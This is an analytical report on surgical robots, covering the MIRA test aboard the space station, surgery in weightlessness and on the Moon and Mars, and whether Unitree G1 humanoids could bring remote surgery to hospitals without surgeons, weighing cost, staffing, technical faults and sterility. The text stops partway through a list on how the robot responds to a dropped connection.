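The first surgical robot in space was a version of MIRA, the small robot that the surgeons in Chicago and Bethesda later used on cadavers. Shane Farritor, an engineer at the University of Nebraska, had worked on such robots for over 20 years with money from NASA and the US Army, and co-founded Virtual Incision to sell them. MIRA has two arms that work inside the patient, with a camera between them. Farritor said in NASA's *Robotic Surgery in Space* (2024) that the only change for the flight was to shorten the middle section by about three inches.

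The robot weighed about 2 pounds (0.9 kilograms) and worked inside a locker the size of a microwave oven. It reached the station in early February 2024. Astronaut Loral O'Hara removed the packing foam, connected the locker and switched it on. In the first experiment, the robot cut bands by following a programmed path, with nobody steering. The team ran this experiment first so it would have some results even if the two-way connection failed.

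On 10 February, six surgeons took turns at a console in Lincoln, Nebraska. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Surgical robot passes space test with flying colors* (2024) describes the task. Ten rubber bands stretched across metal panels to the left, right and front of the robot. The surgeon had to grip a band with the robot's left arm, pull it tight and cut it with the scissors on the right arm. Each band allowed two cuts, for a total of 20. The engineers told the surgeons not to cut any piece free, because loose debris could endanger the station.

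The university puts the delay at two thirds to three quarters of a second, and Ted Voloyiannis, one of the surgeons, puts it at 0.65 to 0.85 seconds. This was probably the full-loop delay, from a surgeon's movement to seeing the result on video, although the university describes it as the time until the robot moved. The round trip through the relay satellites takes about half a second, which leaves 0.15 to 0.35 seconds for the robot, the computers and the video. If the robot had taken 0.65 seconds just to respond, the surgeons would have waited about 0.9 seconds or more to see it move.

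Voloyiannis had expected a longer delay. The robot felt close to normal at 0.65 seconds, but at 0.85 Voloyiannis had to make a small movement and wait for the result. The engineers also tried several motion-scaling factors. Depth was also hard to judge, and Voloyiannis solved this by watching the instrument's shadow grow thinner on the band as the instrument came closer.

Farritor said that all six surgeons completed their tasks. Each did two or three, for a total of probably about 15. A robot that failed on 18% of attempts would still complete 15 in a row about one time in 20. The use of rubber bands is a bigger limitation than the small number of tasks, because rubber bands do not bleed, move with breathing or contain hidden arteries. The surgeon could also wait as long as necessary before each cut.

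The test was an engineering success, showing that a light robot can survive a launch, run on the station's power and data connections, and follow commands from a surgeon on the ground. The team also did the same tasks on Earth to measure the effect of weightlessness. Two years later, Khanna and colleagues wrote that the formal results of this comparison were still awaited.

### Since the MIRA test

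Farritor hoped to fly the robot again, but much of the later progress has been on the ground. American regulators authorised MIRA for sale in the same month as the space test, after a trial of 30 operations at three sites. Virtual Incision's website, which also carries the company's *Surgery in space* (2024), lists a further clearance in August 2026 for removing the womb in non-cancerous conditions. Unlike any humanoid, MIRA is now both a medical product and a space experiment.

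NASA's newest medical robot is more of an assistant, which an astronaut directs by voice. *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (Dille, 2026), published in October 2026, describes a proof of concept that could help with medical needs and routine tasks on the Moon and Mars. *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts its success rate at 85% and calls this a sign that the robot is at an early stage. That seems fair, because if the rate applies to single steps, a ten-step job would succeed only about one time in five.

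Other researchers are preparing for specific operations. Euronews' *Cataract surgery on Mars?* (2026) reports a test of eye implants in space. Even if an implant proves suitable, a person or robot would still have to insert it.

### What weightlessness changes

When a surgeon in orbit pushes on a patient, the two drift apart, so both must be fastened down, preferably to the same frame. The tools must also be secured. In the rabbit experiments, a tray used magnets to hold steel instruments and a block of foam to hold needles.

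Blood was easier to manage in the animal experiments than one might expect, because surface tension held most of it against the tissue in domes. *Surgery in space* still warns that blood floats, blocks the view and contaminates the area. Blood from an artery can leave as a stream of droplets, though the edge of the wound usually breaks up the flow. During keyhole surgery, blood sometimes spread over the organs in sheets and hid them.

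According to *Robot-assisted surgery in space*, an advantage of keyhole and robotic surgery is that the closed abdomen keeps blood and fluid out of the cabin. For open operations, teams have tried canopies with sleeves for the surgeon's arms. The most advanced enclosure is a clear dome that seals against the skin and fills with circulating salt water. The water carries away blood and smoke, and raising its pressure slows the bleeding. On a short Virgin Galactic flight to the edge of space, the dome held its pressure and cleared imitation blood.

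Organs also move. In pigs, the bowel floated towards the front of the abdomen, where a needle pushed through the abdominal wall to wash out the cavity could have pierced it. But when surgeons pumped in gas for keyhole surgery, the abdomen became rounder, the bowel stayed clear of the wall and the view was good. The gas probably explains the difference, since another team found keyhole surgery impractical without it. Chest surgery was harder because the lungs floated forward and got in the way.

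Any robot that works through ports will therefore need gas in space, and the ports must not leak it into the cabin. On Earth, surgeons warm the gas to keep the patient from getting cold. In orbit, warm air does not rise, so heat stays around the patient and the warmed gas might make them too hot.

Anaesthesia has been tested much less in space than surgical technique. The Neurolab crew anaesthetised rats by injection. Research on people has mostly used volunteers lying in bed with their heads tilted down, which shifts body fluids roughly as weightlessness does. In these studies, the common anaesthetic propofol behaved almost normally. Some researchers prefer ketamine. Numbing only part of the body uses fewer supplies and lets the patient recover faster, but the technique takes longer to learn and is unsuitable for major abdominal surgery. In weightlessness, air bubbles in a drip bag do not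 rise to the top and could enter a vein, so technicians would have to remove the gas from the fluid before launch.

Supplies must stay sterile for years, and radiation can spoil the drugs. *Robot-assisted surgery in space* adds that dust and other particles in the cabin do not settle and could drift into the wound. After the operation the patient heals more slowly, has a weaker immune system and is more likely to get blood clots.

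All the equipment has to fit within the same limits on mass, volume and electricity as food, fuel and spare parts, which rules out a full-size surgical robot like the da Vinci. MIRA's low weight of 0.9 kilograms is an advantage, but it does not include the console, the gas supply or the dome.

### The case for a humanoid

Surgery would be rare on any mission, which is the best reason to send a robot that can also do other work. With 0.06 emergencies per person per year, most of which would not need surgery, a robot that only performs surgery would probably go unused on a trip to Mars and back. Khanna and colleagues want a robot that routinely handles experiments and can perform surgery after a change of tools. Regular use would also reveal faults before an emergency and keep the crew in practice.

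A humanoid fits part of this description. It can hold instruments made for human hands, which the crew could use themselves if the robot broke down. UC San Diego suggests that Surgie could fetch tools and clean up after an operation. Robots could also take over routine tasks on long Moon missions so that the crew has more time for science, according to Carroll (2026) in *NASA Equips Astronauts, Industry with Robotic Intelligence*.

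But none of this work requires a human shape. The picture with Carroll's article shows a single robotic arm lifting a bag through a hatch-like opening. Honda and the company Redwire are developing an automated laboratory system for commercial space stations (Tomaswick, 2026, *Honda Wants to Put a Robotic Lab Assistant*). An arm on a rail could do many of a humanoid's jobs in a small cabin, and it has fewer joints that can fail.

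### The G1 in orbit

The G1 was built to walk on Earth. In orbit nothing would press its feet against the floor, so it could not walk, and the software that keeps it upright would be correcting for a downward pull that the robot no longer felt. The team would have to clamp it in place, which might help with surgery, because drift of the robot's base was one reason for the repeated recalibration in San Diego. The legs would then serve no purpose, and the patient's breathing would still move the ports.

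Heat would be another problem, because a humanoid has motors in its arms, legs and waist, and in orbit the air they warm does not rise away from them. The motors would need fans or metal parts to carry the heat away. The electronics would need protection from radiation, and the robot would have to survive the shaking of a launch. Its plastics, glues and coatings would also have to meet NASA's rules on fire and on gases that escape into the cabin air. Engineers can solve these problems, but the result would be a new robot, heavier and so much more expensive than the off-the-shelf model that Liu's argument that a humanoid is cheap would no longer apply.

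The G1 weighs 30 times as much as MIRA. This is a decisive disadvantage unless the humanoid replaces several other machines, whose weight should then be counted too. MIRA also avoids the humanoid's greatest technical weakness, the need to pivot long instruments about several ports and keep locating those ports. MIRA's arms bend inside the patient's body, so it also takes up less room under a canopy or dome. Khanna and colleagues favour robots that enter through a single cut, which is hard to reconcile with their wish for a machine that can do everything.

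The two wishes are easier to meet together if two machines share the work. A small robot could operate, while a humanoid or an arm hands over instruments and clears away waste. Khanna and colleagues give humanoids roughly this assisting role. They also suggest that a humanoid could read out checklists and answer the surgeon's questions, though a loudspeaker would be enough for that.

### Robonaut 2

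NASA sent a humanoid robot, Robonaut 2, to the International Space Station in 2011. It had a head, a torso and two arms, and could do simple housekeeping on its own under human supervision. In 2014 NASA sent up a pair of legs with grippers instead of feet, so that the robot could hold on to handrails. The robot later developed electrical faults and returned to Earth for repair in 2018.

Robonaut 2's medical trials took place on the ground. A surgeon wearing virtual-reality goggles and gloves that gave a sense of touch used the robot to find the jugular vein with ultrasound, in preparation for inserting a line. The surgeon also used it to lift the tongue and jaw with a laryngoscope, the instrument that exposes the windpipe for a breathing tube. A medical officer may have to do both jobs in an emergency, and a robot with humanlike hands could use the standard equipment for them.

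Khanna and colleagues also report that the robot's hands were too large, that the base of the thumb lacked support, and that the operator could not fully control the wrist and arm. The San Diego team avoided the first two problems by bolting the instrument to the robot's hand. That works for keyhole instruments, but it loses some of the advantage of a hand, because someone has to change the mount along with the tool.

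NASA's Robonaut 2 is only one robot, with technology from before 2011, and today's humanoids are lighter and far cheaper. But Robonaut 2, unlike the G1, was designed for space from the start, and it still did not become dependable. If one humanoid served as porter, laboratory assistant and surgeon, a breakdown would also leave the crew without all three.

### Earth orbit

For almost any condition that can wait a day, returning a patient from a space station to Earth is safer than operating on board. Remote surgery would make sense only for a patient who might die on the way, for example from internal bleeding, but such an emergency would be hard to treat with a signal delay of 0.65 to 0.85 seconds. Surgeons have cut rubber bands at this delay, but in Yip's pig trial, operating with even a half-second delay was very difficult. A robot like MIRA could be worth carrying because it is so light.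 A humanoid would need to do other work to justify bringing it, and its legs are useless in weightlessness.

### The Moon

The Moon suits a humanoid better than a spacecraft does. It has a sixth of Earth's gravity, so dropped instruments and spilled blood fall, and experiments on aircraft suggest that stitching is no harder in lunar gravity than on Earth. A G1 could in principle walk there, once engineers had adapted its balance. But it would press on the floor only as hard as a 4.5-kilogram weight does on Earth, so its feet would slip easily when it pulled on something. A permanent base would also have more room than a spacecraft and plenty of lifting and carrying to do.

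With a communication delay as long as the one between Earth and the Moon, the surgeons of NEEMO 9 needed 10 minutes to tie a knot on a model. A crew on the Moon could give antibiotics to a patient with appendicitis and start the three-day journey home. For heavy bleeding, they would need someone at the base who could open the abdomen and pack the wound, with advice from Earth.

### Mars

Surgeons on Earth cannot directly control a robot on a Mars mission, and evacuating a patient would take months. Khanna and colleagues think robotic surgery may be the best technique for such missions, mainly because a robot can do some of the work and make some of the decisions by itself. But they also write that robots cannot yet make independent decisions and are unlikely to do so soon. Until they can, a robot needs an operator on board. When Khanna and colleagues compared techniques, they found extensive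 evidence for open surgery in weightlessness but little for robotic surgery.

For now, a surgeon with a small set of instruments would serve a crew better than any robot. Mission planners may resist sending one, because they tend to value engineering skills over medical ones and because the surgeon could also be the patient. A second person would need enough training to operate, and a robot might first be useful in helping that person. Khanna and colleagues expect people to reach basic competence faster with a robot than with hand-held keyhole instruments, and suggest controls like the two joysticks that astronauts already use for the space station's large robot arm. The console would be on board, a few metres from the patient, as in San Diego.

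## Would a humanoid help a hospital that has no surgeon?

A humanoid would probably not help a hospital that has no surgeon much, because someone beside the patient must be able to open the abdomen if the robot or the connection fails, and that person is normally a surgeon. It could do more for a hospital that has a general surgeon but no specialists, but it would still have to compete with simpler kinds of help and with purpose-built robots that are getting cheaper.

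### The team's argument

The San Diego team's case for humanoids has four steps:

1. There are too few surgeons, so patients wait longer or go without treatment. A robot would let surgeons operate in places where none of them work.
2. Purpose-built surgical robots don't suit such places. They weigh about 1,800 pounds, need a large team to set them up and usually require the hospital to refit the operating room, according to UC San Diego. Yip thinks this would be prohibitively expensive for remote and poorly equipped hospitals.
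3. A humanoid weighs 60 pounds, costs a fraction as much, fits into a room built for people and holds tools made for human hands.
4. Between operations it could do other jobs, such as fetching tools and cleaning up.

Liang and colleagues add that proprietary supplies, maintenance contracts and long training have kept robotic surgery in large, well-funded hospitals. Yip has been cautious about how soon humanoids could help. In describing his case for them in 2025, UC San Diego wrote that humanoids would not relieve the shortage of health workers "anytime in the near future".

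### Too few surgeons, or surgeons in the wrong places?

The United States could be short of 10,000 to 19,900 surgeons by 2036, according to a forecast cited in *Surgeon Shortage Calls for Action* (Newman, Tsai and Coffron, 2025). At present, the uneven distribution of surgeons may be the bigger problem. A 2018 government report found that rural areas had only 69% of the general surgeons they needed, while large cities had more than enough.

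In 2019, 60% of rural American counties had no surgical care, according to the American College of Surgeons, and a surgeon in South Dakota described journeys of two to six hours to find a doctor. Many places without a surgeon have a hospital that could house a robot. The American College of Surgeons' *Shortage of rural surgeons* (2018) cites a 2006 study that found 925 counties without a surgeon, half of which had a hospital.

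The gap will probably widen. Government projections summarised by Advisory Board (2026) suggest that in 2038 areas outside cities will have 42% of the doctors they need, compared with 95% in metropolitan areas. These figures cover all doctors, not only surgeons.

Telesurgery could help where surgeons are unevenly distributed, because a city surgeon with time to spare could operate on patients in a rural hospital. It does not increase the total hours surgeons have available, and today's humanoid would take up more of those hours per operation because it is slower than existing surgical robots.

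Poorer countries have few surgeons to spare, even in their cities. *The Evolution of the Specialist Surgeon Workforce* counts 2,555 surgeons for 412 million people in 12 countries of East, Central and Southern Africa, or 0.62 per 100,000. Rural America has five times as many per person, even counting only general surgeons. Remote surgeons for these African countries would mostly have to operate from abroad, as they did for the patients in Luanda.

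*Surgical health policy 2025–35* (Nepogodiev, Picciochi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people worldwide go without at least 160 million operations they need each year. This is the shortfall from a benchmark of 5,000 operations per 100,000 people, not a count of patients. Other methods give very different results, and *The correlation between surgical, anaesthetic and obstetric workforce and surgical volume* cites an estimate of 321 million. The often-quoted figure of 4.8 billion people without access to safe surgery dates from 2015, and nobody has updated the model behind it.

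The humanoid also can't do many of the missing operations. Global health researchers judge access to surgery by three procedures: caesarean section, emergency opening of the abdomen and treatment of an open fracture. All three are open surgery, and the humanoid has only worked with keyhole instruments. In the least developed fifth of countries, 35% of operations are obstetric, compared with 7% in the most developed fifth.

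### What the low price leaves out

Unitree sells the basic G1 for $13,500, before tax and shipping. That version has no hands, and buyers cannot program it. The San Diego team almost certainly used the research version, the G1 EDU, because the team's software has to control the robot's arms and wrists. Unitree gives the EDU's price only on request. MIT's *JZF F*, a laboratory equipment page, lists a December 2025 quote of $60,000 for an EDU with three-fingered hands. The Next Web reports that the price with dexterous hands can exceed $67,000.

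Surgery might not require hands with fingers, because the San Diego team used mounts to hold the instruments. A robot used only for surgery could therefore cost less. But without fingers it could hardly fetch tools or clean a room, so the team's argument about other jobs would no longer apply.

A da Vinci costs from $500,000 to several million dollars, according to The Next Web. Even at $67,000, a humanoid costs less than a seventh as much as the cheapest da Vinci. But a humanoid has only two arms, compared with a da Vinci's three or four, so a hospital that wanted robots to hold the camera and pull tissue aside as well would need a second humanoid, for a total of about $134,000.

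That still buys only the robots. A working system would also need:

- a surgeon's console
- a stereo camera that fits through a port
- wristed instruments, with mounts and motors to work them
- engineers to set up and adjust the robot, at least for now
- maintenance after the warranty, which lasts 8 months for the basic G1 and 18 for the EDU
- certification as a medical device
- a secure connection with a backup

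Remote surgery makes the console cheaper for the rural hospital. The console would stand where the surgeon works, and one console could serve robots in several hospitals.

Liang and colleagues do not give a price for the complete system. Chinese public hospitals paid an average of 13.32 million yuan, about $1.9 million, for a keyhole surgery robot in the first half of 2026, according to 林 (2026), in *降价约1/4后，国产腔镜机器人涌进“拼生态”时代，谁来为创新买单？*. Even if the humanoid system cost $600,000, that would be less than a third as much, so the team is probably right that it would be cheaper to buy.

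Certification could raise the price of humanoids. Liang and colleagues concede that humanoids may be cheap partly because their makers face lighter regulation and less liability than makers of surgical robots. Unitree tells users to keep people at a safe distance from the G1 and not to modify it dangerously, but a surgical robot has to work with its instruments inside a patient and an assistant beside it. Either Unitree would have to accept risks that it now tells customers to avoid, or another company would have to adapt, test and insure the robots, and charge for it.

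Running costs matter as much as the purchase price. Intuitive earned about $6.02 billion from instruments and accessories in 2025, when its robots were used in about 3,153,000 operations. That is roughly $1,900 per operation. At that rate, a hospital doing 200 operations a year would spend $380,000 a year on these supplies, or $1.9 million over five years, which is as much as the average robot costs in China.

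A humanoid would avoid this expense only if its own instruments were cheap or lasted a long time. They are not quite the ordinary tools on which the team bases its argument. One company makes them and does not publish their dimensions, so the engineers had to measure them by hand. Staff who worked with the robot on the pigs asked for it to work with standard keyhole instruments.

The humanoid's low purchase price, the strongest part of the team's case, would help most in hospitals with few patients. In China, even a hospital that does three robotic operations a day needs 3.5 to 5 years to earn back the cost of a Chinese-made robot, according to Huxiu's *国产手术机器人营收暴增* (2026). Few hospitals are that busy. China had 502 multi-port robots in 2024. Robotic keyhole operations that year totalled 143,200, according to Huxiu's *国产手术机器人十年蛰伏* (2026), or about 285 per robot, slightly more than one per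 working day. At that rate, earning back the cost would take roughly 9 to 13 years, and a small rural hospital would need longer.

### Size and the operating room

Unitree lists the G1 as 1.32 metres tall and 35 kilograms with its battery, which is shorter and heavier than UC San Diego says. Two G1s would still weigh less than a tenth as much as a da Vinci, so a hospital with an ordinary operating room could probably avoid a refit. But the G1's short arms limit its reach, and the larger humanoids that the team plans to try would be heavier and probably more expensive.

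Some hospitals have no operating room in which to put a humanoid. *Closing the global surgical divide* puts the cost of building and equipping one at $2 million to $5 million, and says the room also needs special power, water and sterilisation systems. The article argues for histotripsy, which destroys tumours with ultrasound, and its case is stronger if conventional surgery looks expensive. But even if a basic room cost a tenth of the lower figure, or $200,000, it would cost three times as much as the MIT laboratory's robot.

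### Who must be in the room

In San Diego a veterinarian, surgeons, engineers and support staff worked beside the animals. A human patient in a distant hospital would need a similar team:

- an anaesthetist
- a nurse to hand over sterile instruments, and another to fetch supplies
- someone to place the ports, move the camera, change instruments and apply clips
- someone to position the robot and restart it after a fault
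- someone who can convert to open surgery and stop heavy bleeding

One person can do several of these jobs, as the local surgeon did in the Canadian service. But the anaesthetist has to stay with the patient throughout, and anaesthetists are scarce too. The Becker's article *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* reports that the United States will have 83% of the anaesthetists it needs that year.

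The patient also needs care after the operation. Nepogodiev and colleagues estimate that 3.5 million adults a year die within 30 days of surgery, and argue that better-equipped hospitals could save more patients who develop complications. If bile leaks into the abdomen three days after a gallbladder operation, someone has to notice and treat it. The distant surgeon could operate again only if the robot, the bedside team and the connection were all available at short notice.

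### What the distant surgeon adds

Someone who can open an abdomen, control bleeding and finish the operation can usually remove a gallbladder, if necessary through a larger cut. A remote surgeon would therefore add fairly little for gallbladder removal, the only operation the humanoid has done on a live animal, though the patient might have smaller scars and recover faster. If nobody in the hospital has those skills, starting the operation would be reckless.

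The best case for a humanoid is a hospital with a general surgeon but no specialist, where the general surgeon could be present while a specialist operates remotely. A general surgeon may be able to stop a kidney bleeding without being able to cut out a tumour and save the rest of the kidney. Some specialists are also scarcer. Advisory Board reports projected American shortages in 2038 of 34% for vascular surgeons and 27% for chest surgeons. A Duke University project, described in Duke Today's *Bringing Specialized Surgery to Rural Communities Through Robotics* (2026), examined teleoperation as a way to give rural patients specialist surgery without long journeys to major medical centres.

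Chinese surgeons already operate on patients remotely. Yangcheng Evening News's *千里隔空操刀，国产泌尿微创技术走向世界！* (2026) reports that urologists at Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou have operated from there on patients in several other hospitals, including one in Longmen county and one in Kashgar, 4,000 kilometres away. These operations have included removing a cancerous bladder and a tumour close to the kidney's main vessels.

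However, they used a purpose-built robot. Cutting out a kidney tumour requires quick, precise stitching, while a gallbladder operation normally requires none inside the abdomen. So far, the humanoid has done an operation for which a rural general surgeon needs little help. Nobody has tested it on the operations for which that surgeon would need a specialist.

A hospital could also train someone other than a surgeon to handle emergencies. *Surgical Disease Burden, Outcomes, and Roles of Non-Physician Clinicians* considers clinicians who are not doctors as a short-term answer in Uganda, where fewer than a quarter of people can get to a hospital that offers surgery in under two hours. A clinician who could open an abdomen and control bleeding might stand in for the surgeon at the bedside. But that clinician could also do urgent operations by hand, with advice over a video link, so the hospital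 would not need a robot.

Yip also aims to develop an "autonomous surgical assistant" for communities that struggle to staff a full surgical team. This would avoid much of the difficulty because the robot would help a surgeon who is in the room but has nobody to hold the camera. The surgeon could take over at once if the robot failed, and the hospital would not need a long-distance connection. This looks like a more realistic early use, though it would not help a hospital without a surgeon.

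### Moving patients, surgeons or skills

Alternatives to telesurgery have reached far more people. Xinhua's *跨越山海 远程机器人手术连通千里医患* (2026) reports on a Beijing meeting marking 100 remote operations by Rong Liu's team, which began working on telesurgery in 2018. The article also reports that doctors read more than 68 million scans remotely for Chinese counties in 2025. The Global Surgery Foundation, which pays for training and better facilities, says it strengthened 23 facilities that year and reached a population of nearly 25 million.

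| Approach | Where and when | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Telesurgery | Rong Liu's team, Beijing, by July 2026 | about 100 operations |
| Telesurgery | Zhujiang Hospital urologists, by July 2026 | nearly 20 operations, against over 1,200 robotic operations in all |
| Surgical robots, nearly all with the surgeon on site | China, 2024 | 143,200 operations |
| Remote reading of scans | Chinese counties, 2025 | over 68 million |
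| Training surgeons | Ten African countries, 2015 to 2022 | 706 more surgeons |
| Better facilities and training | Global Surgery Foundation, 2025 | 23 facilities, for nearly 25 million people |

These numbers measure different things. The 25 million are people the foundation says it reached, not patients who had surgery, and a scan is much quicker than an operation. But the gap between 100 operations and 68 million scans is too wide for these differences to explain. A county hospital can get an expert's opinion on a scan with only its own scanner and a connection, but it needs a robot and a full surgical team for a remote operation.

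**Moving the patient** is the simplest alternative for planned surgery, which can usually wait for a journey. But some people never make the journey, or make it too late. Nepogodiev and colleagues report that 14.2% of groin hernia repairs in low- and middle-income countries are emergencies, compared with 6.8% in rich ones. Remote surgery close to home might reach some of these patients earlier. It would be less useful once the hernia became an emergency, because the robot, the team and a distant surgeon would all have to be ready, perhaps at night.

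Visiting surgeons can place the ports, convert to open surgery and teach the local staff, and they can treat several patients on one trip. They cannot easily deal with complications after they leave, but a remote surgeon has the same problem. Telesurgery saves travelling time, so it is more useful when the journey is long or the hospital needs the specialist often. For a few patients a month, a visit is probably cheaper than a robot and a reserved network connection.

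**Training local surgeons** takes longest, about 9 to 14 years in the United States, but its effects last. The ten African countries in the table went from 1,690 surgeons to 2,396. If each of the 706 additional surgeons does 200 operations a year, together they add about 141,000 annually, more than a thousand times the Beijing team's total. Population growth cancelled out most of this gain, so the number of surgeons per 100,000 people rose only from 0.53 to 0.59.

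If the hospital already has a surgeon, remote guidance needs little more than a camera and a connection. Telesurgery can also train local surgeons. Chen Xiong, a surgeon in Xinjiang, told Xinhua that local surgeons used to leave their jobs for a time to watch leading experts, and can now take part in remote operations in their own hospitals. He thinks this shortens their training, though he gave no measurements. If he is right, a successful programme would gradually reduce the need for remote surgeons.

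Cheaper purpose-built robots are the humanoid's most direct competitors. The average price that Chinese public hospitals paid for a surgical robot fell by a quarter in a year, from 17.69 million yuan to 13.32 million. They bought only 27 robots in the first half of 2026, and part of the fall came from hospitals choosing Chinese models (63% of purchases) over the da Vinci. 林's figures for 2025 imply that robots from other makers cost on average about 43% less than a da Vinci. Since January 2026, China's national pricing guidelines have included a separate charge for remote surgery, which should make it easier for hospitals to recover their costs.

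Some of these robots have already treated patients at a distance, so their makers are years ahead of anyone who wants to sell a surgical humanoid. But few hospitals have one. An executive at one manufacturer told 林 that China has nearly 2,000 top-tier hospitals and only 600 or 700 keyhole surgery robots, and some hospitals own several. Most county hospitals will probably wait years for one, which leaves a market for a much cheaper machine if it can be made safe enough to use.

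## What must the machine do that it cannot do yet?

The humanoid's low price is an advantage only if the robot can complete an operation without engineers beside it, and in San Diego it could not. Most of its faults can plausibly be fixed. But some that delayed the team by a few minutes in a laboratory could end an operation in a village clinic, and operating from far away adds requirements that the team did not have to meet.

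### Losing track of the ports

Breathing and the drift of the robot's base left the software working with the wrong pivot point. The arm could then misplace the instrument tip and strain the abdominal wall.

The team smoothed the estimated port positions, but smoothing adds a delay. At 12 breaths a minute, a port travels from one end of its range to the other in about two and a half seconds. Software that averages the last second of measurements is about half a second behind. Less smoothing shortens the delay but passes more of the camera's errors on to the instrument.

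The bench tests could not reveal this problem because the training boxes held the ports still. The ring and peg results are therefore poor evidence of how the robot would perform on a breathing patient.

Liang and colleagues want more accurate ways to locate the ports, software that tolerates port movement, and instruments with published dimensions, because measuring the instruments by hand added errors to the same calculation. Fixing the robot to a stand, as the Johns Hopkins researchers fixed theirs to a chair, would keep the base from drifting. Breathing would still move the ports, because an anaesthetist can pause it briefly for a delicate step but not for half an hour.

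### Short, weak arms that overheat

Michael Yip said in *Beyond da Vinci* (Oitzman, 2026) that the robot's short arms were probably its major limitation. A surgeon using hand-held instruments has to reach over the patient and sometimes into the assistant's space.

Liang and colleagues compare the G1's arm span of about 450 millimetres with an adult's 1.6 to 1.8 metres. This probably exaggerates the difference. A robot 1.32 metres tall must span more than 450 millimetres with both arms out, so the figure is more likely the length of one arm. An adult's arm is roughly 600 to 700 millimetres long, so the robot's would be about a third shorter.

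Most keyhole operations need an instrument that can sweep a cone of 60 to 90 degrees and reach 10 to 20 centimetres beyond the port. The team calculated that the humanoid could match the research da Vinci's working space of about 6 litres, but only if the ports were in certain places. The space shrank as a port got closer to the robot's chest. Surgeons would therefore have to place ports to suit the robot as well as the patient. If a vessel started to bleed outside the robot's reach, someone would have to move the robot before the surgeon could treat it.

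Staff also found the robot weak. They had to reposition it often, and the surgeon had to be especially vigilant, even though gallbladder removal involves only a small area. Bowel surgery would be harder because it covers much more of the abdomen.

The robot sometimes overheated, which interrupted the work. Liang and colleagues do not explain why, but an electric motor draws current, and so produces heat, even when holding a load still, as surgery often requires. If a hot motor switched itself off to prevent damage, the arm could go limp with an instrument inside the patient. The larger humanoids the team plans to try should have longer arms and stronger motors, but they would also put more weight beside the patient.

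### Clips, instrument changes and touch

A person did the clipping because no clip applier fitted the robot. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree G1 Humanoids Perform Teleoperated Pig Surgery* wrongly lists it among the steps the robots handled. A distant surgeon would have to leave clipping to the bedside team, who would need a skilled keyhole surgeon for it.

Engineers could probably motorise a hand-held clip applier, much as they did the grasper. But the motor would have to close every clip completely, since a loose one can slip off and let blood or bile leak.

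Slow instrument changes are dangerous mainly when the surgeon suddenly needs a different tool. If an artery starts to bleed while the robot is holding scissors, three minutes is far too long to wait for a grasper. A docking rack would speed up changes, but someone at the bedside would still need an instrument ready at another port.

Cho and colleagues confirm that the Johns Hopkins system gave its operator no sense of touch, and Liang and colleagues do not mention force feedback in describing theirs. Fox News' *Humanoid robot performs medical procedures via remote control* reports that in earlier tests by the San Diego laboratory, the robot needed human help to apply enough force for intubation, and that its trouble with needles pointed to a need for better touch feedback.

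Most da Vinci robots give surgeons no sense of touch, so surgeons have managed by watching how far the tissue stretches. Over a long-distance connection, they see the stretching late. Cho and colleagues suggest force feedback, software that limits force automatically, or more training. For remote surgery, the force limit looks the most useful because it can act at once at any distance, whereas delayed force feedback may push the surgeon's hand at the wrong moment. The robot would need sensors that can distinguish pressure on an organ from friction in the port.

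### Keeping the robot sterile

Hospitals sterilise reusable instruments, usually with pressurised steam in an autoclave, and cover equipment near the patient with sterile drapes. The San Diego team put gloves over the robot's arms. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not meet the standard for human surgery, and that no commercial humanoid has parts that can go through an autoclave. They report no follow-up of the pigs, so the operations did not test whether the gloves would prevent infection.

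The team suggests transparent sterile drapes. These would have to let the arms move freely without blurring the head camera's view of the port markers, because blurred markers make the pivot point less accurate. The drapes would also trap warm air around motors that already overheat.

The hand is the hardest part to cover with a sterile drape, because the motor that works the jaws sits right next to the instrument. Purpose-built surgical robots have a sterile adapter that carries the motor's movement through the drape, and the humanoid would need something similar.

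Sterility also complicates using one robot for several jobs. If it cleaned the room after one operation, staff would have to disinfect and drape it before the next. Even a robot that only assisted the surgeon would need this preparation. UC San Diego says one of the jobs Yip has in mind for humanoids is handing over instruments, which the robot must not contaminate.

### A fall or a power failure

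In San Diego the robot wore a harness to keep it from falling into the operating area. The system can function without the harness, as Liang and colleagues write, but only as long as nothing goes wrong. A da Vinci has a heavy base and stays upright with the power off, but a standing G1 needs working motors and software to balance. If it fell with its hands attached to two instruments, its 35 kilograms would pull on those instruments, which act as levers inside the patient.

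A harness can keep the robot from falling, but its arms may still sag. Modern humanoids increasingly have motors that yield easily to outside forces, and without power, arms with such motors may sink under their own weight. If 100 millimetres of an instrument's 300-millimetre shaft were outside the body, a 20-millimetre drop at the handle would raise the tip by 40 millimetres, unless tissue stopped it first.

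Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails would prevent this, and a backup battery would give staff time to remove the instruments. A fixed stand would prevent falls, but the robot could then walk only between operations.

The surgeon in the Johns Hopkins experiment said the most important safety feature was "an elegant way to abort the operation". The surgeon wanted the robot to warn of a fault in advance and withdraw from the patient in a controlled way. A bent instrument tip can catch on tissue or the port during withdrawal, so with these instruments the robot or a person must first straighten the tip by lining the handle up with the shaft.

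### What the staff thought

After the pig operations, the team surveyed four surgeons and trainees who had set up the robot, assisted at the bedside or worked at the console. Each answered only about their own job, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Job | Respondents | Effectiveness | Readiness for clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, port placement and docking | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Bedside assistance | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
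| Surgeon's console | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Overall | 4 | not asked | 2.5 |

The average overall readiness score of 2.5 is slightly below the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. If all four people gave whole numbers, their overall scores add up to 10 and the scores for their separate jobs add up to 11, so at least one person rated the whole system less ready than their own part of it.

Four answers are too few to support much else. If one person had given a score two points higher, the average would have been 3. Only one person rated the console. All four had also helped with the operations, which may have made them more generous than an outsider, or more aware of the faults.

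Their comments are more useful than the scores. They praised the robot's compact size and its console, and said dissection was smooth when the robot stayed within its limits. But they considered the pauses a major limitation that the team must address before anyone uses the robot on people.

### When the connection drops

A surgeon in another city needs a robot that responds safely when commands stop arriving. A da Vinci can do this fairly well by holding still, because its arm controls the shaft. The humanoid holds only the handle, so when breathing moves the port, the tip moves even if the handle stays still. If the jaws were holding the gallbladder, they would tug at it with every breath.

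The robot would therefore have to keep following the ports without the surgeon. In San Diego, the workstation that calculated the arm movements was part of the console. If engineers moved that console to another city, a broken connection would cut the robot off from the software that protects the abdominal wall. Even with a good connection, every correction for breathing would arrive late. A remote version needs this software on a computer beside the patient.

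Other responses depend on what the instrument is doing:

- If it is sealing tissue with electric current, the current should stop at once.
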